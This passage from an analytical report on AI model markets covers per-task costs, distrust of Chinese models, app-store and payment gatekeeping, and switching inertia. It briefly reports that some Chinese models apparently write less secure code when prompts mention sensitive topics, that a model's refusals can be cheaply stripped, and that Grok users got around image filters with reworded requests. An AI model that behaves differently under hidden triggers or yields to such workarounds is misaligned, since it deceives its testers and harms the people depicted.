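A router, which is software that sends each request to one of several models, can make the choice automatically. For example, it might send an easy question to a quick model and a difficult one to a model that deliberates. Borri and colleagues think better routing may be one reason the cost per token of agents' work has fallen. But in the invented example, a router that compared only list prices would send every task to model B, and the company would pay 60% more. The router needs data on the cost per task. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* similarly advises customers to choose a model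 by "the economics of the full task".

Falling prices also make wordiness matter less. In the journal version of their study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 1.2-cent difference between models A and B would shrink to less than a tenth of a cent within a year. Buyers in the logit model respond to the difference in dollars, so a difference that small would have almost no effect on their choice.

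Despite these savings, Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025 because customers kept moving to better models. Newer models may also do more work on each task. Sonnet 5 cost about twice as much per task as Sonnet 4.6 at the same list prices. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%.

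The cost of wordiness is therefore becoming trivial for a short chat, but it can still be high for an agent. A company that ran 100,000 tasks like those in the Intelligence Index would have paid about $437,000 more for Fable 5.1 than for Astra. Ten weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, so the company could save far more by changing models than by trying to make Fable concise.

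Cheaper tokens don't shorten the wait, either. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 at 62 tokens a second, so writing 78,000 tokens takes it about 21 minutes. In its *Comparison of Models*, the fastest model in November 2026, GPT-6 Luna at low effort, takes 0.6 minutes per task. Luna is much less capable, but when someone is waiting for simple work, the time saved could matter more than any difference in cost.

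## How much does a model's country of origin limit its adoption?

Official restrictions keep Chinese models out of many government systems but mostly don't cover private use, and some American companies have adopted these models. By November 2026, Airbnb was using one for customer support, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had built its flagship model on another. Some private buyers surely distrust Chinese models, but market figures can't show how much this limits adoption, because the models also tend to be cheap, which attracts buyers.

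### What buyers infer from a country

The company and country a model comes from give buyers a clue about qualities they can't easily inspect. When a bank considers a Chinese model, its lawyers may worry that the Chinese government will obtain customer data or that the model will avoid topics China censors. They may also fear that the model has a hidden loyalty that would lead it to act against the bank's interests in rare situations.

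How serious these worries are depends on where the model runs. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers release open-weight models, which a company can download and run on its own machines.

| Concern | Chinese developer's app or API | Downloaded weights on the buyer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities obtain the buyer's data | Possible if prompts go to servers in China | Much less likely |
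| The model censors its answers | Likely on some topics | Likely, but the buyer can retrain it |
| The model has hidden flaws | Possible | Possible |
| The developer cuts off access | Possible at any time | Affects only newer versions |

A buyer can detect most censorship by asking the model about censored topics. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. Censorship hardly matters for many uses, such as on a vacation rental site, where few people ask about Chinese politics.

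Hidden flaws are harder to rule out. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China warned that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. They cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A company that tested such a model only on ordinary programming tasks would not notice the flaw. The flaw need not be deliberate, because training a model to avoid a subject might also damage its other work on that subject.

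Relying on a model's country of origin makes more sense the weaker a buyer's tests are. Suppose a company believes that 5% of models from one country have a serious hidden flaw, compared with 1% of those from another. If its tests catch 80% of flaws and never raise a false alarm, a model from the first country that passes has about a 1% chance of being flawed, the same as an untested model from the second. If the tests catch only 10% of flaws, the chance is still about 4.5%.

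### Bans on devices, apps and private use

Most of the action against DeepSeek has consisted of banning it from government devices, which stops officials from using it at work. Removing an app from stores stops everyone in a country from installing it in the usual way, although people who already have it may be able to keep using it. A general ban would also forbid private companies and individuals to use the model.

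| Place | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from app stores |
| Taiwan | January 2025 | The government told public agencies not to use DeepSeek |
| Australia | February 2025 | The government banned DeepSeek from federal systems and devices |
| South Korea | February 2025 | The foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers, and new app downloads stopped until April |
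| Virginia | February 2025 | The governor banned DeepSeek's apps from state devices and networks |
| US intelligence | December 2025 | A law restricted DeepSeek in national security systems |
| US civilian agencies | July 2026 | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them |

The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 46* (2025) bans everyone from using DeepSeek's apps on the state's wireless networks, including visitors on their own phones. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists the governor's reasons, which included Chinese access to data and studies showing that DeepSeek failed to block harmful prompts. Virginia was therefore objecting partly to the model's tendency to refuse too little.

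Texas and New York restricted DeepSeek by executive action, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep it and other Chinese models off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

The DHS order is the broadest of the American measures. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that it also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The order is dated July 24, 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register until October 20. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began on July 24, it ended four weeks before publication. DHS acted under the same 2018 supply chain law that the Pentagon had used against Anthropic.

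DHS mainly worried that officials who typed sensitive information into DeepSeek's app could be exposing it to Chinese intelligence, because DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to access companies' systems. This is a weak reason to ban an American product that runs DeepSeek's model on American servers. DHS also warned that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That warning could apply to such a product, but the research DHS cited was about flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

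Agencies may struggle to find these products. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking them as a major challenge.

None of these American measures is a general ban. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek.

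Both the Chinese government and American companies restrict Chinese access to American models. Besides its registration rules, China blocks ChatGPT with internet filters. OpenAI cut off API access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude, wherever they operate. Chinese buyers therefore have little opportunity to show whether they would choose an American model.

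An American origin can be a disadvantage abroad too. After the export controls on Claude Fable 5, a foreign company that depends on an American API has to consider that new controls could cut off its access, whereas nobody can remotely withdraw weights it has already downloaded.

### How large is the discount?

Device bans probably have little effect on total use, because they don't cover most people's own phones and computers. DeepSeek's weekly use in the Edison survey quadrupled in spring 2026, more than a year after Virginia's ban. Use might have grown faster without the state bans, and the survey came before the DHS order.

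South Korea's suspension of downloads is a better test. It lasted about ten weeks and applied to all new users, so researchers could compare DeepSeek's downloads and daily use with those of other chatbots before, during and after the suspension. If downloads recovered fully afterward, the government's warning probably had little lasting effect on the public. But DeepSeek had become famous only weeks earlier, and curiosity about it may have been fading anyway.

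A ban forces people to stop using a model whether or not they distrust it, so researchers need another way to measure distrust. They could show buyers identical answers and vary only the stated country of origin. Suppose two models have the same price and quality, and buyers choose each half the time without labels but choose the one labeled Chinese only 27% of the time with labels. In the logit model, the label has lowered its utility by 1. If an extra dollar a month lowers utility by 0.02, as in the earlier example, the Chinese model would have to be $50 a month cheaper for buyers to choose it half the time again.

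People might exaggerate their distrust of the Chinese model in such an experiment, since they would lose nothing by rejecting it. A company that would have to pay for the American alternative might decide differently.

### Chinese models in American companies

The House chairs began their investigation in April 2026 and examined Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

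At this scale, even a small difference in price can outweigh considerable distrust. If an American model cost one cent more per summary, Airbnb would pay an extra $2,500 a day, or about $910,000 a year. Switching would be justified only if Airbnb valued the reduction in risk at more than that. Much of the risk is already gone because the models run on servers in the United States, which the committees accept substantially reduces the danger of sending user data directly to China.

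DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each of which had cost at least $5,000 to run, for a total of at least $125,000. That would be trivial for a company of its size, though the true figure could be far higher.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so measures based on payments to AI developers, such as Ramp's, would miss their use of Chinese models. Counts of visits to Chinese companies' websites would also miss it.

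Distrust of a country can reduce adoption only if buyers know which country a model comes from. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base. Until then, a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could have chosen Composer 2 believing it was American.

The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and since they chose companies that used Chinese models, the cases can't show how common such use is. According to the report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company might download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while a hobbyist might download ten and delete them all.

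Companies that want open weights also have few strong American models to choose from. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. A company that distrusts Chinese developers may still choose one of their models if it is much better or cheaper.

### Chinese models on OpenRouter

Developers on OpenRouter seem to have few reservations about Chinese models. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax was the most used there in February 2026, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth, according to Axios. OpenAI's most popular model ranked thirteenth.

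This ranking overstates how well Chinese models do in the wider market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* points out that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent from OpenRouter, and these are the companies most likely to have lawyers review a supplier. OpenRouter also serves customers around the world, so its rankings don't measure American or Western use alone.

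Measuring adoption in tokens also favors cheap models. If Chinese models processed 30% of a platform's tokens at a tenth of their competitors' average price, they would receive only about 4% of the revenue.

A lead on OpenRouter can also disappear quickly. Yukun Zhang and his coauthors found that a leading model's share of revenue typically halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly because competitors release newer models. They also found that capability affected demand about as strongly after they adjusted for each company's appeal as before. This suggests that developers on OpenRouter value capability whichever company supplies it. But the adjustment would also hide any lasting penalty for Chinese companies, so the finding doesn't show that developers ignore a model's country of origin.

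The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* attributes Chinese models' popularity on OpenRouter and Hugging Face to their lower cost. It also describes a warning from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that this popularity could reinforce itself. According to the commission's *Two Loops*, this could happen because cheap models spread through factories, logistics and robotics, where they generate data that improves later models. American companies that run downloaded models on their own servers would contribute little to this process unless they shared their data.

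### Would the House chairs' proposals reduce adoption?

The chairs compare Chinese AI to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairs expect Chinese models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because companies can adapt and rename them. They also think replacing the models could take months.

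DoorDash's estimates only partly support this comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately, which is much faster than any carrier could replace its cell towers. Dependence is therefore a bigger concern where a company has built a complicated system around one model.

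The terms may also get worse once companies depend on these models. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company could keep using the version it had downloaded, but that version would gradually fall behind competing models.

Some of the report's other warnings have little to do with whether Airbnb or DoorDash should use a Chinese model. The chairs cite an assessment that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Someone could cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. That is a serious danger, but attackers could download the model even if every American company avoided it. The chairs also note that the Chinese military has sought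 to use DeepSeek, but that doesn't show that the model behaves badly when an American company runs it.

Their 12 recommendations would affect adoption in different ways:

- An American open-weight initiative would give companies an alternative to Chinese models.
- A provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would let buyers see where those models come from.
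- A ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk critical infrastructure would remove the choice altogether for those uses, apart from a narrow waiver for federal work.

The ban on contract work could apply to far more companies than the DHS order. But its effect would depend on whether a contractor had to avoid Chinese models throughout its business or only in its government work. If DoorDash delivered meals to a federal office, a narrow rule might still let it use Chinese models in the rest of its business.

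Critics of Chinese models doubt that companies will avoid them voluntarily. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, expects companies to ignore security in pursuit of "a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Another think tank, CNAS (2026), argues that widespread adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads its ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

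Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) gives the opposing view from Chinese state media. Experts it interviewed called the investigation politically motivated and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. China has an interest in that argument, but the warning about costs is plausible. The chairs themselves acknowledge that American developers don't yet match the price and performance of Chinese open models. A ban without a comparable alternative would make some companies pay more or accept a weaker model.

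### Who makes the decision?

Distrust seems to matter most when governments choose a model, while engineers care more about price and quality. DHS excluded DeepSeek without having to compare its answers or prices with a competitor's. A developer on OpenRouter can try a Chinese model in minutes and keep it if it works. An official who approves a Chinese model may also be blamed for a leak but gets little credit for saving money, whereas an engineer with a fixed budget notices the savings immediately.

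The role of corporate lawyers is less clear. DoorDash had authorized its 25 Chinese model families, so at least one large company's approval process did not rule out Chinese models. But the House investigation looked at companies that had adopted these models. The committees had little reason to examine a bank whose lawyers had rejected them, and there could be many such banks.

A company can also trust a Chinese model with some tasks and not others. In Ramp's data, nearly all businesses using platforms that offer Chinese models also paid Anthropic. Such a business might use Qwen for summaries of routine support calls and Claude for confidential contracts. Distrust would then reduce the Chinese model's share of the company's work, but the company would still use it.

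Cursor may offer the best chance to see how private buyers react to a model's origin alone. When an independent developer identified the Moonshot model inside Composer 2, customers learned where the model came from, but the product had not changed. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, could compare customers' use of Composer 2 in the weeks before and after the discovery, and check whether large companies reacted more strongly than individual programmers.

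## What do app stores and other platforms filter out?

App stores and payment companies mostly act against sexual images of real people and sexual content that reaches children. They tend to enforce these rules only after outsiders complain. They seldom interfere with how often a model refuses, how much it flatters users or its political leanings. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store in January 2026 over sexualized images, but it never did. Civitai, a much smaller site where people share image-generation models, lost the ability to take card payments in May 2025 over similar content.

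### Where a private company can block a model

A gatekeeper is a firm that stands between an AI model and its users and can exclude the model. In the logit model, a gatekeeper changes whether buyers can get a product but not how much they like it.

| Gatekeeper | Example of a rule | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Apple and Google ban apps that "nudify" people, meaning that they create fake nude images of them | Rejecting an update or removing the app |
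| Payment companies | Mastercard bans sales that are illegal or that it thinks would damage its brand | Ending card payments |
| Cloud marketplaces | Microsoft's Azure by default filters sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content from many models | Blocking the answer or suspending the customer |
| Model hosts | Hugging Face bans sexual content made without the consent of the people shown | Deleting or disabling the model's page |
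| Messaging platforms | WhatsApp's business terms exclude general-purpose chatbots | Ending access to the platform |

Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that Apple added an explicit ban on "nonconsensual intimate imagery" to its guidelines in October 2026, three days after the watchdog group asked it for comment. Before that, Apple could rely on broader rules, quoted in PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X*, against pornography and content that is offensive or "just plain creepy". Google also requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output.

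Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for banks and payment processors, which then decide which websites to serve. A website may never learn who objected to it. When online stores withdrew many adult video games in 2025, Mastercard said that it allowed "all lawful purchases", according to the blog post *Creative Freedom vs. Corporate Gatekeeping* (2025). But processors also have to consider Mastercard's rule about its brand, which a lawful sale can break.

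### Grok's sexualized images

In early January 2026, people used Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photos and shared the results on X. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps. By then X had apparently limited image generation for non-paying users, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026).

Apple said little in public but was already negotiating with the developers. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter Apple sent the senators on January 30, which NBC News later obtained. Apple had found that X and Grok violated its guidelines and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again, warning that it might remove the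 app. It approved Grok only after further changes.

Most of the changes xAI announced that month affected the product around the model. It reserved image editing for paying subscribers and blocked image generation in some countries, neither of which requires retraining. It also limited edits to photos of real people, which it could have done with a filter or retraining. Apple's threat was probably only one of the reasons for the changes. Blocking a feature country by country looks more like a response to national regulators than to Apple, which applies the same guidelines everywhere.

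The changes helped but did not solve the problem. In April, NBC News reported finding dozens of new sexualized images from the previous month, far fewer than in January. NBC also found that some users got around the limits by asking for towels, sports bras or skintight costumes, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. Grok stayed listed throughout. Both stores still offered it on December 3, 2026, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner who wants the app removed.

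### Civitai and the card networks

Users upload most of the models Civitai offers, including small add-ons that let an image model reproduce a particular person or style. The site makes money by selling memberships and "Buzz", a currency that people spend to generate images.

In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, and stopped people from earning money on content showing real people, as 404 Media reported. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments would still stop on May 23, after which users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency, or start a membership. Civitai told users that the processors had decided it was "still outside their comfort zone". It kept the new rules because specialist processors would not begin talks without them.

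The same month, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. It cited both new laws and payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

A processor has this much influence because it can cut off all of a site's card payments over a small part of its content. Suppose the disputed content brings in 5% of a site's revenue and card payments bring in 90%. If banning the content would save the card payments, the site can expect to earn more by banning it whenever it thinks the chance of losing them is above 5/90, or about 6%.

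Civitai removed the banned models from its catalog, but anyone who had downloaded one could still run it or upload it elsewhere. Many creators moved to a competitor, Tensor.Art, but by July it was under the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities. Moving to another host worked for only about two months, at least for people who wanted a large, convenient site.

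Enforcement had been lax before then. 404 Media found that the payment company Stripe was doing business with Civitai even though Stripe's rules excluded adult content.

### Age limits on companion apps

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the company's ban on open-ended chat for users under 18 to lawmakers and lawsuits rather than to app stores. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes how the product changed. Teenagers kept tools for making videos and stories with its characters, and the company began estimating users' ages with its own software and outside services such as Persona. Adults could still talk to the model as before.

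Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, but the age limit doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites court documents, as reported by 404 Media, showing that the company spent about $7 million a month on computing in the first eight months of 2026 ($56.1 million in total), while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It had been spending even more on computing before the age limit.

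Character.ai's subscription revenue reached a record $2.8 million a month in August 2026, nine months after the ban began. The company credits marketing, and teenagers may not have paid much before the ban. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company reported 12 million monthly users without saying whether it counted them before or after the ban, so the effect on usage is unknown.

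Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court that any buyer would need effective age checks and would have to remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists (filing described in Rijo (2026), *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The second demand concerns the characters' behavior, which an age check doesn't change.

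Apple did remove the listing for another companion app, Talkie, made by the Chinese company MiniMax, though the app itself did not change. On November 17 and 18, 2026, it disappeared from all 51 national App Stores that had carried it (Faisal, *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, 2026). Journalists had collected parents' accounts of sexual and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. The app was listed as suitable only for adults, but thousands of children had reportedly used it (IANS, *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns*, 2026).

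### WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose chatbots

A platform can also exclude models for reasons unrelated to their values. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's service for businesses to exclude companies whose main product there was a general-purpose AI assistant. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew ChatGPT and Copilot from WhatsApp before the ban took full effect on January 15, 2026, while Meta's own assistant remained available there.

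Meta said that the chatbots were straining a system it had built to let businesses talk to their customers. Whatever the motive, the rule does not depend on how a model behaves. An airline could still use an OpenAI model to answer questions about flights on WhatsApp, but OpenAI could not offer the same model there as an assistant. OpenAI would still have had to withdraw ChatGPT if it had refused more, flattered less or moved to the political center.

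Competition authorities treated the ban as a possible abuse of market power. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. In February 2026, the Commission told Meta that it also intended to order interim measures. Meta then offered to let competing chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee. Charging a fee would make little sense if Meta had thought the chatbots were dangerous.

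OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. That is 20 times the number of signatures the QuitGPT campaign claimed, although most of the WhatsApp users could switch to ChatGPT's own app or website.

### How easily do people get around the filter?

After Apple removed Talkie from the App Store, copies already on iPhones kept working. People could also use Talkie's website, and Android users could still download the app from Google Play.

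An app that loses its listing therefore shrinks slowly. Suppose 40% of its users have iPhones, and 20% of users quit each month but new ones normally replace them. If Apple removes the app, about half of the iPhone users will remain after three months, and the total audience will be down 20%. After a year it will be down 37%, or less if some iPhone users find the website.

Researchers could measure this by comparing Talkie's use on iPhones and Android phones before and after November 17, since Apple removed the app but Google hadn't as of the following week. The news coverage could have put off parents on both kinds of phone, but it would not explain a gap in use that opened between them. Researchers can't run a similar test with Grok because it never left either store.

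App stores also miss many apps that break their rules. The Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with parental controls, and tried 14 search terms. Apple's and Google's stores both blocked obvious terms such as "undress", but ordinary ones such as "face swap" still led to apps that could create fake nudes. The group found 135 of these apps in all. Parental controls often failed to block them because developers supply the information that determines an app's age rating. Apps that Apple or Google later removed still worked on the test phones.

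The group reports that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These figures greatly overstate the demand for fake nudes because they cover everything the apps do. The apps averaged about 41 million downloads each, so many were presumably popular photo or video editors that most people installed for other reasons. Sherman describes the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's own revenue, but the stores normally keep only a commission.

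### Do large developers get gentler treatment?

Apple considered at least three versions of Grok before approving one, but it seems to act faster on smaller apps. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudify apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026). A day after that report, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reported that Apple had removed several. In November, Apple removed 19 more that had hidden deepfake tools behind ordinary features, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

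Comparing Grok with those 19 apps is unfair, though, because developers built the apps to deceive Apple's reviewers, while Grok is a general assistant that people also use for many harmless tasks. Talkie is a better comparison because it also has many harmless uses, and it had 11 million monthly users when Apple removed it. But the complaints about Talkie centered on children's conversations, and Apple may have warned MiniMax privately first, as it had warned xAI.

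The difference in payments is harder to dismiss. Civitai lost card payments despite tightening its rules, while xAI responded to its own scandal by making image editing a paid feature. Grok's owner could evidently still collect money, since Ramp's data show a growing share of businesses paying it in October 2026. Even the large video game store Steam removed games under pressure from payment firms, but smaller companies seem to have less bargaining power. Itch.io, a much smaller game store under similar pressure, said it had "limited ability to push back" compared with Valve, which runs Steam (PC Gamer's *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors'*).

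Political pressure can matter as much as size. According to AppleInsider, the three Democratic senators who wrote about Grok complained that Apple and Google had quickly removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. The Trump administration had demanded that removal, while the demand about Grok came from the senators, who had no power to enforce it.

### Which dispositions do gatekeepers leave alone?

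App stores and other platforms seem to set a minimum standard for sexual content and child safety and leave most other behavior to developers. Grok stayed in Apple's App Store after its antisemitic posts of July 2025, even though Apple's guidelines also prohibit discriminatory content.

Cloud marketplaces have also accepted models despite their political behavior. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, less than two weeks after its release, even though it censors its answers about China. Microsoft added Grok that May, days after it had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Azure's filters can block hateful answers, but they don't stop a model from taking a political side.

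One exception came in June 2022, when Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an abusive message board. Hugging Face objected to the model's own behavior, which no filter or age check would have changed. But GPT-4chan was one person's experiment rather than a commercial product.

Sexual images are easier to police than most dispositions. A reviewer can establish in a few minutes that an app makes fake nude images of people, but would need a large set of test conversations to show that it flatters users too much. The law is also clearer. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. No comparable law covers flattery or needless refusals.

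The public record may still understate how much gatekeepers influence models' other behavior. Apple's threat to xAI stayed secret for more than two months, even though senators and journalists were asking about the app. A developer that changed its model after a private warning about less notorious behavior would have little reason to tell anyone.

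## How much do habit, defaults and switching costs slow selection?

Habit, defaults and switching costs probably slow selection a great deal among people who use a single chatbot, but much less among developers who buy models through a marketplace. On OpenRouter, customers make half of their eventual response to a change in the available models within about five and a half weeks, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Among consumers, YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* reports that 80.4% of panelists who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025 were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. Many of them may have stayed because they liked ChatGPT, so the figure reflects satisfaction as well as inertia.

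Inertia also gives developers more influence over which values people encounter, because someone who never reconsiders which assistant to use still gets a new model whenever the developer replaces the old one.

### Why people stay

Some people keep using the same assistant out of habit, without considering others. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. People who mainly used Claude rated habit 3.3 out of 5 as a reason for their choice, the lowest rating for any platform, and rated how well Claude suited them at 4.0, the highest. Habit was therefore a substantial reason even for this group.

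Others stay because of switching costs, which are the money, effort or loss involved in moving to another model. An assistant that remembers its user's job, family and preferences is more useful than one that doesn't know them yet. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that switching costs become psychological as well as practical when the memory includes intimate disclosures.

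A modest switching cost can outweigh a disposition that the user would otherwise pay for. In the earlier logit example, a disposition that raised utility by 0.1 was worth five dollars a month. If switching to the model that has it takes two hours, which the user values at $60 in total, the switch takes a year to pay off, and the user would have to expect the advantage to last that long.

Companies have more to move when they switch models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the connections between a model and a company's other software, the credentials and access rules for those connections, libraries of prompts, and internal tests tuned to one model's behavior. A company may also have a contract that runs for another year.

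A model's dispositions can add to switching costs. Suppose a clinic has spent months writing instructions that get a cautious model to answer medical questions. The same instructions might make a more permissive model reckless, so the clinic would have to rewrite and retest them before switching.

Large customers can recover switching costs much faster than small customers. If testing a new model costs $20,000 and the model saves one cent per task, a company with a million tasks a month breaks even in two months. A company with 10,000 tasks a month would need almost 17 years.

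### A model of inertia

Suppose that a fraction h of users reconsider their choice each month and everyone else stays put. Then

next share = (1 − h) × current share + h × target share

where the target share is what the model would get if everybody chose afresh, as in the logit model. Take a model with 50% of the market whose developer improves its personality, raising its target share to 60%. If h is 5%, its share rises to 50.5% after one month and 54.6% after a year. It takes about 13 and a half months to get halfway to the target.

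The delay weakens the developer's incentive to make the improvement. Over the first year, the gain averages 2.7 percentage points instead of 10. If a competitor copies the new personality after six months, the developer will have gained just 2.6 points by then.

A more realistic example would include new users, who have no old choice to stick with, so growth speeds up selection. If the number of users grows by 4% a month, the model's share reaches 56.6% after a year. A more realistic example would also allow for people who may never reconsider. If half of users never do, the other half reconsider at a rate of 10% a month, and the number of users stays constant, the model's share reaches 53.6% after a year and never exceeds 55%.

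The same equation applies to a short controversy. Suppose a model's share and target share are both 50%, and a scandal lowers the target to 30% for one month before it recovers.

| | Everyone reconsiders every month | 5% reconsider each month | 15% reconsider during the scandal, then 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the end of the scandal | 30% | 49% | 47% |
| Share a year later | 50% | 49.5% | 48.4% |
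| Total loss (percentage points × months) | 20 | 20 | 60 |

If h is constant, inertia spreads the loss over a longer period but doesn't reduce it, because the users who left are as slow to return as the others were to leave. An analyst who looked only at the month of the scandal would see a one-point dip and could easily conclude that users didn't care.

A scandal does more damage if it makes people reconsider a product they would otherwise have kept using. The Pentagon dispute probably did this, since US uninstalls of ChatGPT roughly quadrupled in a day.

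### How quickly do developers switch?

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* fits a similar equation to weekly data from OpenRouter, using the logarithms of shares. It finds that customers close about 12% of the remaining gap each week. At that rate, they close about as much of the gap in five weeks as the users in the example, with an h of 5% a month, close in a year.

Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, also found that use of new models rises rapidly and levels off within weeks. Some releases mostly attracted new use, while others mostly replaced use of existing models.

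A large shift between models doesn't always mean customers have chosen different values. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. Four weeks after Anthropic released the next version, it had lost three quarters of that share. If the two versions behaved alike, the shift would hardly change the average disposition of the models used on the platform.

A model's share could also fall because the applications that use it lose customers, even if none of them switches models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tested this by following 277 applications. Switching within applications accounted for more than the whole decline in leading models' share over their first six months, because applications that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the others, which offset some of the loss. A new leading model typically became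 one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter.

Applications for role-play and creative writing were slower to switch models than those for coding, with a leading model's share falling by about 4% a week rather than 9%. Attachment to a model's personality could explain the difference, since a role-play user would immediately notice a change in a character's voice. But a model drops out of these data when it leaves an application's top ten, and when the researchers filled in the missing weeks with estimates, the rates were closer, at 3% and 5%. Slower adoption of new models in role-play could also make the old ones appear to last longer.

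The study expects companies that have tested and integrated a model to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

### How quickly do consumers reconsider?

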